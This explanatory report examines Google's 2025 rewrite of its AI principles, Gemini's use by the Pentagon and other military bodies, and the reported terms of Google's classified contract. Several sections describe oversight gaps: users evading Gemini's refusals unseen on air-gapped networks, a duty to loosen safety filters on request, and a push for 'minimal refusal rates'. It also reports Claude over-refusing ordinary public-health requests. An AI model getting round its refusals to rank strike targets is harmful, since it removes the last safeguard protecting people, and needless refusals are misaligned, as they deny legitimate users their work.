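| Weapons | Google won't design or deploy weapons, or technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people | Not mentioned |
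| Surveillance | Google won't design or deploy technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Not mentioned |
| Harm | Google won't pursue technology likely to cause "overall harm", and accepts material risks only if benefits "substantially outweigh" them | Google develops AI where "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
| International law and human rights | Google won't pursue technology whose purpose "contravenes" widely accepted principles | Google uses "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align with widely accepted principles |

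The test in the "harm" row was already in the 2018 principles, where Google said under its first objective that it would proceed if the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks. That test applied to everything, but Google also ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, however large the benefits. The 2025 revision kept the test and removed those exclusions.

Google also kept a distinction that helps it sell Gemini. In the February 2025 post, Hassabis and Manyika wrote that the company would consider whether a project required "bespoke research and development" or relied on general-purpose technology that was already widely available. The 2018 principles had a similar line. Under this test, selling an army the same model that an insurance company buys presumably raises fewer objections than building a targeting system for that army.

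### What a weighing test allows

Suppose a friendly government asks Google to write software that steers an armed drone to its target. Before February 2025, Google's principles required it to refuse because the drone is a weapon. Now Google can weigh the benefit of deterring an invasion against the risk of civilian deaths. It might still refuse. In February 2026, Google dropped out of a $100 million drone swarm contest after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. But the public learned of this only in April, through Bloomberg, and different managers could decide otherwise next time.

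It's also much harder for anyone else to show that Google has broken this kind of rule. Under the old text, an employee who found that Google was building a weapon could point to the exclusion and ask for an explanation. Staff did roughly this in the 2024 letter, which TIME reported, when they asked DeepMind's leaders to make sure the company upheld its AI Principles. To make the same argument today, an employee has to dispute Google's estimate of benefits and risks, probably without seeing it.

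The references to international law don't fill the gap. International law bans some weapons, such as chemical ones, and restricts how armies use the rest, but a company can build ordinary guided missiles without violating it. Google's commitment on this point is also looser than it was. In the new AI Principles, Google promises oversight and feedback mechanisms that "align with" user goals, social responsibility, and principles of international law and human rights. When the user is an army, its goals may be what the other two are supposed to restrain. Hassabis and Manyika were firmer in their post, writing that Google's work would "stay consistent with" international law and human rights.

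The 2025 rewrite had some merit. The old clause depended on a technology's principal purpose, and Gemini doesn't have one. By 2025, the old text would have let Google sell a model to almost any military customer, though it still sounded strict. A policy of openly weighing benefits against risks is arguably more honest. But Google could have fixed the same problem by banning particular uses, such as choosing people to attack, instead of removing the ban.

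The 2025 rewrite may have affected Gemini less so far than the headlines suggested. The 2018 text would probably have allowed GenAI.mil, where Pentagon staff draft reports. The rewrite made more difference to work in which Google itself builds or adapts something for a weapon, and it removed the clearest written objection to that work.

### Criticism and Google's first reply

Criticism came within a day. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, called the change a broken promise to limit military use. It cited a WIRED report that Google had replaced the old commitments with vague language that could allow work on weapons and surveillance. The Verge connected the rewrite to the 2014 sale, noting that Hassabis had told WIRED in 2015 about terms in the acquisition that restricted DeepMind's technology.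 Hassabis, who had helped obtain that earlier limit, co-signed the post announcing the new policy.

The news agency AFP noted in a report published by Fortune (2025) that the change came just weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing is suggestive but isn't evidence of a deal, and Google was already selling AI to military customers before Trump returned to office.

Google said little at first. A spokesperson declined to answer specific questions from Tiku and De Vynck. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that Google shared the blog post when Bloomberg asked for comment. Google referred AFP to the same post, which did not mention the promises AFP was asking about. Hassabis defended the change in interviews soon afterwards. He told Axios that the company's values had not changed, according to *Google's Hassabis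 explains shift on military use of AI*.

### What the written policies say now

Google's AI Principles still don't mention weapons or surveillance, and Google doesn't appear to have changed the three principles in 2026. In its progress report that February, Google (2026) said its work was guided by the principles it had updated in 2025. ConductAtlas, an automated service that tracks companies' terms, had recorded no change by its last capture on 21 October. Its September copy includes a sentence about risk mitigation, unrelated to military work, that wasn't on the page in December 2025, so Google may have reworded the description of its safety process.

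**The Google Cloud Acceptable Use Policy** sets rules for customers. It lists "violence that can cause death, serious harm, or injury" as an example of prohibited "illegal activity". This is more naturally read as a ban on unlawful violence than on all violence, and most governments would say that their air strikes are lawful. TIME's 2024 report described the policy as forbidding such violence, which makes it sound as though it would exclude any army.

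Google revised this policy in 2026, but the violence clause has the same wording as in the version that Google (2023) issued two years before the rewrite. The version that Google (2026) published on 9 February had no clause on weapons. By June the policy had one, in a new part that applies only to Google Maps Platform, the company's mapping service for developers. It forbids customers to use the service to assist in the use of weapons in ways that would, or probably would, break the law. This supports the narrower reading of the violence clause, since even here Google forbids only unlawful use. The policy has no specific clause on surveillance, though it forbids "invasive" purposes and violations of other people's legal rights.

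Several Google workers told TIME in 2024 that, for privacy reasons, the company could see little of what government customers did on its systems. If so, Google might not find out if a customer broke the policy.

Google's **Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy** (2024) is stricter as written. It covers Google products that refer to it, and it forbids generating content that facilitates violence or that "tracks or monitors people without their consent". Neither rule is limited to illegal acts. Applied literally, the policy would rule out much of an intelligence agency's work. But Google may make exceptions where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harms, which brings back the weighing test. The policy dates from 17 December 2024, and Google hadn't changed it by August 2026. Whether it applies to the Pentagon depends on the Pentagon's contracts.

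When news of the classified agreement came out in April 2026, Google also said it remained committed to a consensus against using AI for "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight", as quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Google made this commitment in a press statement rather than a policy, and it is far narrower than the 2018 exclusions. It would leave Google free to work on weapons that a person controls and on surveillance abroad.

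**Google DeepMind's Operating Principles**, published in a 2022 post, were still on the lab's website in August 2026, with weapons and surveillance under "We will not pursue". Two months after the merger, The Next Web (2023) still described the principles as current and gave autonomous weapons as an example of what they excluded. Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have withdrawn or reaffirmed them since. The post describes them as consistent with Google's AI Principles, which was true when DeepMind published it.

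## Which military and intelligence bodies use Gemini, and how does it reach them?

The US Department of Defense is by far the largest military user of Gemini on the public record. More than a million of its staff have used the model on an unclassified platform, mostly for office work. Google also offers Gemini on isolated machines for secret and top secret work, but neither Google nor the Pentagon has given a concrete example of its use there. US intelligence agencies can get Gemini the same way, though Google's announcements don't name one that has. Google sees little of what these customers do with Gemini, and probably nothing when they run it on a fully disconnected machine.

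### From Google DeepMind to a military user

Google DeepMind trains Gemini. Training produces a very large file of numbers called weights and shapes the model's behavior, including which requests it tends to refuse. Google Cloud then builds products around the weights. The Pentagon's version, Gemini for Government, comes from Google Public Sector, which sells to government bodies. Government security officials have to approve the systems that run such a product before staff can put sensitive data into it.

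Google DeepMind can improve the Gemini models the military uses without ever dealing with the military. If a researcher in London makes Gemini better at reading charts, the Pentagon gets the improvement with the next version.

Google delivers the model in two main ways:

- **Over an unclassified government cloud.** This is how GenAI.mil works. Users need a common access card (the military's standard smart card) and a computer on the department's nonclassified network, according to Joint Base San Antonio, a military base in Texas. A green banner reminds them what they may share. Gemini can check its answers against Google Search, so the experience is probably close to the commercial product.
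- **By air-gapped deployment.** Here the model runs on isolated machines with no connection back to Google. The product is Google Distributed Cloud, which SC Media describes as working without Google Cloud or the internet. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) that secret and top secret work needs a cloud of this kind, separate from other systems.

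Google's staff may still have access to air-gapped machines. Palmer (2025), in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance achieve DoD Impact Level*, described an isolated platform that Google houses and manages. It can run in Google's data centers or in "forward deployed locations", meaning closer to where troops operate.

Google also sells a portable version, which fits in a rugged case and can stay disconnected indefinitely. Palmer suggested uses such as field translation, cyber analysis and predicting when equipment will need repair. She listed its AI tools as Vertex AI (Google's platform for building and running AI models) and ready-made models for translating, transcribing speech and reading text in images. Gemini wasn't on that list, so portable units used in war zones may not include it.

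### What the security levels mean

The Pentagon sorts cloud systems into impact levels (IL) by the sensitivity of the data they hold. Separately, the United States classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret. Officials mark information secret if its release could seriously damage national security, and top secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave.

| Level | Data it covers | What Gemini has |
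|---|---|---|
| IL5 | Sensitive but unclassified | Approval on GenAI.mil since December 2025 |
| IL6 | Secret | Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash are in scope for Google's provisional authorization |
| Top Secret | Top secret | Google has offered Gemini at this level since at least May 2025 |

The IL6 entry comes from Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, a list Google last reviewed in April 2026. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network infrastructure, issues these authorizations. In 2026 the Pentagon also began announcing AI for "IL7" networks, a less standard label that seems to mean top secret systems or something even more restricted.

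Google got the top secret approval in stages. In April 2024, Palmer announced in *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* that the air-gapped cloud could host secret and top secret work for US intelligence agencies, and top secret work for the Pentagon. She listed translation, speech recognition and other tools, but not Gemini. Constellation Research's *Google Public Sector lands new clearances for Gemini* covers Gemini's own clearance for secret and top secret work. In May 2025, Palmer wrote that Gemini was "available now" at both levels.

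These approvals show that officials trust a system to keep data secret, but they don't limit what users can ask about that data. An officer with access to Gemini at IL6 could use it to plan a budget or compare bombing targets under the same authorization. An authorization also doesn't prove that anyone has used the model.

### The customers

Google's announcements often run together three different things: customers that use Gemini, customers that use other Google AI, and customers that rent ordinary computing. Here is what the public record supports for each body:

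| Customer | Documented | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, unclassified work | Gemini on GenAI.mil since December 2025 | How good the results are |
| Pentagon, classified work | Security approvals, and an agreement to deploy Google's AI | Any particular use of Gemini |
| US Air Force and Navy | Google Cloud services, including aircraft maintenance for the Air Force | Whether those projects use Gemini |
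| US intelligence agencies | Approval to run Google's air-gapped cloud | Which agencies use Gemini, if any |
| British, NATO and German forces | Orders for Google's air-gapped cloud | Whether they run Gemini on it |
| Israel's Ministry of Defense | Google Cloud services, including AI from DeepMind | Use of Gemini on drone footage, which a former employee alleges and Google denies |

### The 2025 award and the launch of GenAI.mil

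On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with leading American AI companies (CDAO, 2025). Kelly (2025), a vice president at Google Public Sector, announced the same day that Google's contract was worth up to $200 million, though Google may earn much less.

Gemini reached ordinary staff five months later. CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) announced the launch of GenAI.mil on 9 December, with Gemini for Government as its first product and free training for all employees. Civilians, contractors and military personnel could use the platform. By early February, five of the six military branches had declared it their main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*.

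### How many people use it

The most quoted figure, 1.5 million users in June 2026, almost certainly counts everyone who had ever used the platform. The claim that these were daily users goes back to Michael, who told an audience at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, that one and a half million people were "using AI every day". Two weeks later, CDAO (2026) reported that over 1.6 million people "have used" GenAI.mil. If Michael had been right, more than nine in ten of the people who had ever tried the platform would have been using it every day, a rate that hardly any software reaches.

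The number of prompts also suggests light use. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) relayed an official count from May of 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, or about 44 prompts per user since December. The platform had passed a million users by early February, and one prompt from each of a million users every weekday from then until late May would have totaled about 80 million.

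It is also unclear what the starting figure of 80,000 counts. Several reports treat it as the number of GenAI.mil users at launch. But Fortune (2026) describes it as the number of personnel using commercial AI tools in December, and Michael cited it while explaining how confusing the rules had been before the department "launched Gemini". So although use grew very fast, the jump from 80,000 to 1.5 million probably compares the people who used any such tool before the platform took off with everyone who had since tried GenAI.mil.

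Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a better measure in September, a weekly count. That count also included use of ChatGPT and Grok, which had been added to the platform on 31 August. Gemini had been the only model there for almost nine months. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, put the number of users at 1.7 million when ChatGPT and Grok were added. A Pentagon official told Vincent that the department wanted to avoid depending on a single AI supplier.

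### What staff do with it

Most documented uses are clerical. Michael cited writing a job description, and said AI could cut the staff time for a report to Congress from 200 hours to five. He offered no evidence that the five-hour version would be as good, and Fortune noted that the quality of the work remained unproven.

In June the CDAO began moving GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defense policy documents, onto the platform, starting with Gemini. Staff have also built agents, which are versions of the model set up for a particular task. DefenseScoop reported more than 100,000 of them in mid-June, and the CDAO wrote of "hundreds of thousands" two weeks later.

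Combat units use the platform as well. Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, names the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps among the units whose workflows a Pentagon team is streamlining. Those workflows could be anything from leave requests to planning a parachute drop, so the units' names alone aren't evidence that Gemini helps them fight.

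Michael said GenAI.mil was for "the average employee" rather than "the warfighters in Central Command", the headquarters for operations in the Middle East. But he also expected simple uses to grow into more "exquisite" ones.

### Classified work

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, to put their AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the AI is for "lawful operational use". News of Google's agreement came out a few days earlier. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google confirmed that it supports "both classified and non-classified projects".

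By the time of the agreement, Google had been advertising Gemini for classified work for about eleven months, so such use was already technically possible. The agreement did change what the Pentagon could do with the model. Some classified use may have started earlier, under older contracts.

The Pentagon describes the work in broad terms. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, July 2026) quotes its plan to "streamline data synthesis" and "augment warfighter decision-making". Gemini could do the first by summarizing 50 intelligence reports on a port, and the second by recommending which ship in the port to sink. The letter also criticizes the Pentagon for telling Congress and the public little about how it uses these tools.

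DefenseScoop noted reports that US forces used AI extensively in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. Michael said in June that specialists still drew up target lists "independent of AI". He said AI could then help decide when to strike those targets by taking into account the weather and the positions of American and allied forces. That is close to the work that critics worry about, but he didn't mention Gemini, and several other companies supply the military with AI. Gemini may have been involved in strikes on Iran, but its involvement is undocumented.

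### Intelligence agencies and allied forces

The evidence shows that US intelligence agencies are allowed to use Gemini, but not whether they do. They have been able to use Google's air-gapped cloud for top secret work since April 2024, and Google offers Gemini on it. In her 2024 announcement, Palmer gave examples of data the cloud might hold, such as personnel records, warnings of cyberattacks and geospatial data for maps, but she named no agency and described no project. At least one intelligence agency has probably tried Gemini, given how widely the rest of the government has adopted AI, but this is a guess.

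In 2025 the British Ministry of Defence, NATO's Communications and Information Agency and BWI, the company that runs the German armed forces' IT, also chose Google's air-gapped cloud platform. Gemini is available on that platform, but customers can also use the platform just to store files and run databases.

### Project Nimbus

Israel's Ministry of Defense is the clearest case of a military customer outside the United States. It gets DeepMind's technology as part of Google's cloud software. Google and Amazon have supplied cloud computing to the Israeli government since 2021, when they won the Project Nimbus contract. TIME reported in 2024 that Google also had a direct contract with the ministry under Nimbus.

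Google says Nimbus isn't aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes internal documents that partly support this. According to the documents, Nimbus covers unclassified work for the ministry and for Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, and a separate contract covers classified work. Google didn't answer questions about whether it was involved in the second contract.

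But the same documents show that Google couldn't restrict what the ministry moved to the cloud. Google's denial concerns the purpose of the contract and doesn't address how the ministry uses the services. A consultancy that Google hired to assess the deal had recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military. By 2022, according to The Intercept, Google had made its full set of cloud AI tools available to Israeli government customers, including the ministry.

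The most specific allegation about Gemini comes from a former Google employee's complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. The complaint accuses Google of helping an Israeli military contractor analyze drone footage in 2024, according to a Washington Post report relayed by The Jerusalem Post. The help allegedly began with a customer support request from an Israeli military email address. The sender wanted Gemini to better identify drones, armored vehicles and soldiers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Google Faces Ethics Controversy Over Gemini Support for Israeli Defense Contractor*. Google denies the allegations.

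### What Google can see

A cloud company normally looks for misuse by checking usage records and scanning prompts with software, and its staff may then review suspicious cases. These checks work only if the data reaches someone at the company who is allowed to look at it.

Under Nimbus, the contract was the main obstacle to oversight. Before Google bid, its staff warned that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software. After winning, Google set up a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who could receive information that they weren't allowed to share with the rest of the company. The team might therefore know about a worrying use but be unable to tell the people responsible for enforcing Google's policies.

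The machines on GenAI.mil are connected, so monitoring is technically feasible. How much Google may read depends on its contract with the Pentagon, and the CDAO's launch announcement doesn't cover this. The Pentagon can evidently count users, prompts and agents. Michael compared the rules for AI to the department's own policies on what staff may look up in web browsers. Under that approach, the Pentagon would do most of the policing, and Google would depend on it to report a problem.

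In an air-gapped deployment, prompts and answers stay inside the isolated system. Google lists audit logging and monitoring among the platform's services, so records of use can exist, but they stay inside too. Where Google manages the hardware, employees with clearances may be able to see some of these records, but they couldn't lawfully share classified details with a colleague without clearance. If the customer runs a disconnected machine itself, Google has no obvious way to see how Gemini is used.

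Gemini's trained refusals still work on an air-gapped network. But Google wouldn't find out if users discovered a way around them, and it couldn't fix the problem until someone installed a new version there.

Even complete records would often leave Google unsure whether a customer had broken its acceptable use policy. If an analyst asked Gemini to list every truck that visited a farm in March, the prompt would look the same whether the list went into a routine briefing or an officer used it to choose which truck to bomb. Since the policy seems to forbid only unlawful violence, Google would also have to judge whether the strike was lawful, which depends on who was in the truck and what the officer knew.

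If Google found a violation, its usual remedy would be to cut the customer off, but it can't do that remotely to a machine that never connects. Under Nimbus, the machines are connected. But when reporters asked a lawyer at Israel's finance ministry whether Google could ever end service to the government, he said that under the tender's terms "the answer is no".

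## What do Google's agreements with the Pentagon permit?

The classified agreement reportedly lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". Google and the Pentagon also agreed that the military "should not" use it for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight. That wording probably doesn't bind the Pentagon, and Google accepted that it has no veto over military decisions. The main remaining limit is US law, which doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Nobody has published the agreement, so this account of its terms relies on what people who knew them told reporters.

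### Where "any lawful use" came from

Most AI companies have a usage policy that forbids some things the law allows. A contract for any lawful use removes those extra limits.

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, adopted the phrase in an AI strategy memo on 9 January 2026. In a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth told Michael's office to put the language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by about 8 July. Defense One (2026) took this to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general, not a higher one.

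The Pentagon had already told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions in fall 2025, while discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) instead links the demand to questions Anthropic reportedly asked about the military's use of Claude, after reports that US forces had used the model in the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The court's chronology is more reliable because neither side disputed it.

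### What happened when Anthropic refused

Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions. Its policy for the Pentagon already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic refused to drop its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

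On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. He also said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

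Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and so far each side has won once:

- **California.** On 27 August a federal judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company didn't meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk.
- **Washington.** On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The vote was 2–1. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that it probably would.

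Google signed its own deal in April, before either of these rulings. Less than three weeks earlier, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. Google therefore knew that a supplier could lose far more than a Pentagon contract by insisting on limits. A ban like the one on Anthropic would be especially costly for Google, which sells advertising and cloud services to a very large number of companies, many of them defense contractors.

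There is no public evidence that the Pentagon threatened Google. Google had dropped its own ban on weapons work a year before Hegseth's memo, so it may have needed little persuading. Even the California ruling wouldn't give Google a right to sell on its own terms, because the judge wrote that the Pentagon remains free to choose its AI supplier. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers.

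### How much of Google's agreement is public

Google signed the deal on 27 April, a person familiar with it told Bloomberg. A Google spokesperson said the deal amended an existing contract and included API access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's own software send requests to a model and receive the answers. The Pentagon can use it to build Gemini into its own programs, which could then query the model automatically, thousands of times an hour.

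The technology site The Information published the most detailed account of the terms. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* attributes part of that account to an anonymous source inside Google and notes that the full contract is classified. Reuters said in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post that it couldn't verify the account. But GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes* summarizes what seems to be a separate news report, in which people with knowledge of the deal described the permitted use in almost the same words, "any lawful governmental purpose". There is therefore better evidence for this permission than for the exact wording of the other clauses.

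More of the text of Google's agreements may become public. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of heavily redacted contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. They include a document on OpenAI's classified work. On 8 September The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent document for Google, and no fuller text or later amendment seems to have appeared by early December.

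The papers cover the Pentagon's July 2025 deals with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Musk's AI company. Google's is probably the contract it amended in April. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four deals also provide for an exchange of information between the company and the Pentagon. This is a closer relationship than selling the Pentagon a subscription to a finished product.

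### Permitted purposes

"Any lawful government purpose" covers nearly everything the Pentagon does, from payroll to bombing. "Government" is also broader than "military", so the phrase would seem to allow Pentagon analysts to use Gemini to help the border police.

The reports don't mention an outside arbiter to decide which uses are lawful. In practice the Pentagon's own lawyers would decide first, and their reasoning might be classified. Google could dispute their decisions, but only about uses it knew of.

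A use can also be lawful because legislators never considered it, which is roughly the gap Amodei had in mind. US agencies have bought Americans' phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Analysts going through such data by hand could follow only a limited number of people. A model could read all of it and write a short profile of everyone who attended a protest, without any new law to permit it.

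### Autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance

The reported text names two uses that Google's AI is "not intended for" and "should not be used for". The first is domestic mass surveillance, and the second is autonomous weapons, which here include "target selection". Both are in one sentence, which ends with the qualification "without appropriate human oversight and control".

**"Should not" is weaker than "shall not".** If a lease says tenants "shall not" keep dogs, the landlord can enforce the rule against a tenant who gets one. "Should not" would probably express only a preference. The same convention applies in federal contracting. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchases, "shall" has traditionally been a command, and "should" has meant what people are expected to do unless the circumstances make it inappropriate. That regulation probably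 doesn't govern a prototype deal like Google's, but Pentagon lawyers know the difference between the two words.

A court could still read the sentence as a promise, because it reportedly begins with "the parties agree" and judges read contracts as a whole instead of ruling on one verb. But the rest of the reported contract favors the Pentagon, because it permits any lawful purpose and denies Google a veto. Critics quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) argued that the language isn't legally binding, and they are probably right.

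"Not intended for" doesn't forbid anything either. It reads like a product warning, and it may be more useful for protecting Google from blame if Gemini fails inside a weapon than for preventing that use.

**The qualification may cover surveillance too.** The grammar allows two readings of "without appropriate human oversight and control". If the phrase applies only to autonomous weapons, the Pentagon should never use Gemini for domestic mass surveillance. If it applies to both, mass surveillance of Americans is acceptable with appropriate human supervision. Splitting the sentence in two could have removed the ambiguity.

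Nobody has defined "appropriate", but the contract's wording resembles the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard in Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service, that standard doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander can meet it by studying the situation and deciding to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets. If "appropriate" means the same thing in Google's contract, the clause permits fully autonomous weapons as long as a person made a considered decision to deploy them.

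Google can argue for a stricter meaning. The contract reportedly requires "control" as well as oversight, whereas the directive requires only judgment. The clause also mentions target selection, which extends it to software that proposes targets without firing at them.

Suppose a Pentagon program uses Gemini to pick 200 targets overnight, and an officer approves them the next morning, spending ten seconds on each. If the strikes comply with the law of war, the program serves a lawful government purpose. Google might argue that ten seconds of review isn't appropriate oversight. The Pentagon could reply that a trained officer approved every target, that the contract sets no minimum review time, and that the oversight wording Google agreed to says only "should".

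### No right to veto operations

The agreement reportedly "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Hegseth had taken the same position in February, when he told Anthropic's representatives that the Pentagon's other vendors would never hold a veto over the department.

The Pentagon could have included this clause, which denies Google a veto over particular operations, and still accepted a firm ban on some kinds of use. Anthropic's position was close to this. Amodei said that the military makes military decisions and that his company had never objected to a particular operation.

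The clause matters because Google's contract seems to have no firm ban to go with it. If Google learned of a use it disliked, it could complain or perhaps decline to renew the contract, but it is unknown whether it could suspend the service. The clause protects only "lawful" operations, so Google would have limited grounds to challenge an illegal one. But it would have to prove the illegality, probably with classified evidence it couldn't get.

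### Adjusting the safety filters

Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Filters are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs, so a company can loosen them without retraining the model.

There are good reasons for such a clause. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Gemini could similarly refuse to tell a military doctor how nerve agents affect the lungs, which would not make anyone safer.

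But the same duty could cover a request to stop Gemini from refusing to rank people for a strike. The reports don't mention any requests that Google is allowed to turn down. This clause may be the most important in the agreement, because the model's refusals and filters are Google's only safeguards that still work on an isolated network.

The Pentagon has asked at least one other supplier for something similar. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said the document wasn't final. OpenAI may well be telling the truth about what it signed, but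 the signed classified update has a section with the same heading, and the government redacted all the text under it. Even if the document was only a draft, it is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted.

### Google's defense

According to the Washington Examiner, a Google spokesperson called it "a responsible approach to supporting national security" to give the Pentagon API access to Google's commercial models under "industry-standard practices and terms". The same statement included Google's commitment on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

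The point about commercial models relies on the distinction between general-purpose and bespoke technology in Google's AI Principles, and it is partly reasonable. But each change Google makes to the filters at the Pentagon's request makes the product less like the one it sells to everyone else.

Google's public commitment closely follows the contract's wording, including "should not" and the unclear qualification about human oversight. It leaves out "control", so it is slightly weaker than the reported clause. Google did not claim that the contract prohibits anything.

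### The announcement of 1 May

Four days after Google signed, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. The first press release listed Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) and Reflection, an Nvidia-backed startup. Oracle became the eighth company later that day, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

In its release, the War Department listed warfighting, intelligence and office work as areas that would benefit. The only limit it mentioned was that the use be lawful. The department also praised suppliers that allow "full and effective use of their capabilities". Having several suppliers strengthens the Pentagon's position in any later dispute with Google over terms, because it could switch to another company.

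### How Google's terms compare with OpenAI's and Anthropic's

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. OpenAI said it had secured red lines against autonomous killing and spying on Americans. The Intercept concluded that the wording allows any use the government considers legal.

| Subject | Google's reported terms | OpenAI's terms | Anthropic's demands |
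|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Any lawful government purpose | Any use the government considers legal, according to The Intercept | Most uses, with two exceptions |
| Autonomous weapons | "Should not", without appropriate human oversight and control | OpenAI says it has a red line | Prohibited for lethal autonomous warfare |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | "Should not", possibly with the same qualification | OpenAI says it has a red line | Prohibited |
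| Refusals and filters | Google helps adjust them on request | The Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates"; OpenAI says it refused | Special government models with looser limits than the commercial ones |

Google and OpenAI both named the two uses that concerned Anthropic, but accepted the general permission that Anthropic refused. Anthropic wanted those uses to stay forbidden even when the law allowed them.

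Anthropic's limits would have been hard to enforce as well. They were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and Anthropic couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a forbidden use by technical means. A firm ban would still have made a difference, because a Pentagon lawyer reviewing a new project can ignore a supplier's "should" much more easily than a written prohibition, and a ban gives an official who knows about a violation something definite to report.

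### What the law requires for autonomous weapons

No US statute bans autonomous weapons or requires a person to approve each attack. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the subject in April 2026, Congress had also not passed any law on how the Pentagon uses AI models or how reliable they must be. Arms Control Today reported that a Senate committee has since approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but committee approval does not make them law.

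Congress requires the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons, but the reporting rules don't restrict the weapons. Under a 2023 law, the defense secretary has 30 days to tell the defense committees about any change to the directive on autonomous weapons and explain it. A later law requires a yearly report, through 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed.

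The law of war restricts autonomous weapons, as it does all weapons. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and must not attack when they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. An autonomous drone that can't tell a soldier from a farmer would be unlawful to use in a village, but might be lawful against warships on the open sea.

The Pentagon's own directive has the most detailed requirements, including senior reviews and a standard of human judgment. But the directive is department policy, so while a commander who skipped a review would be disobeying orders, it isn't clear that this would make the use of Gemini unlawful under Google's contract.

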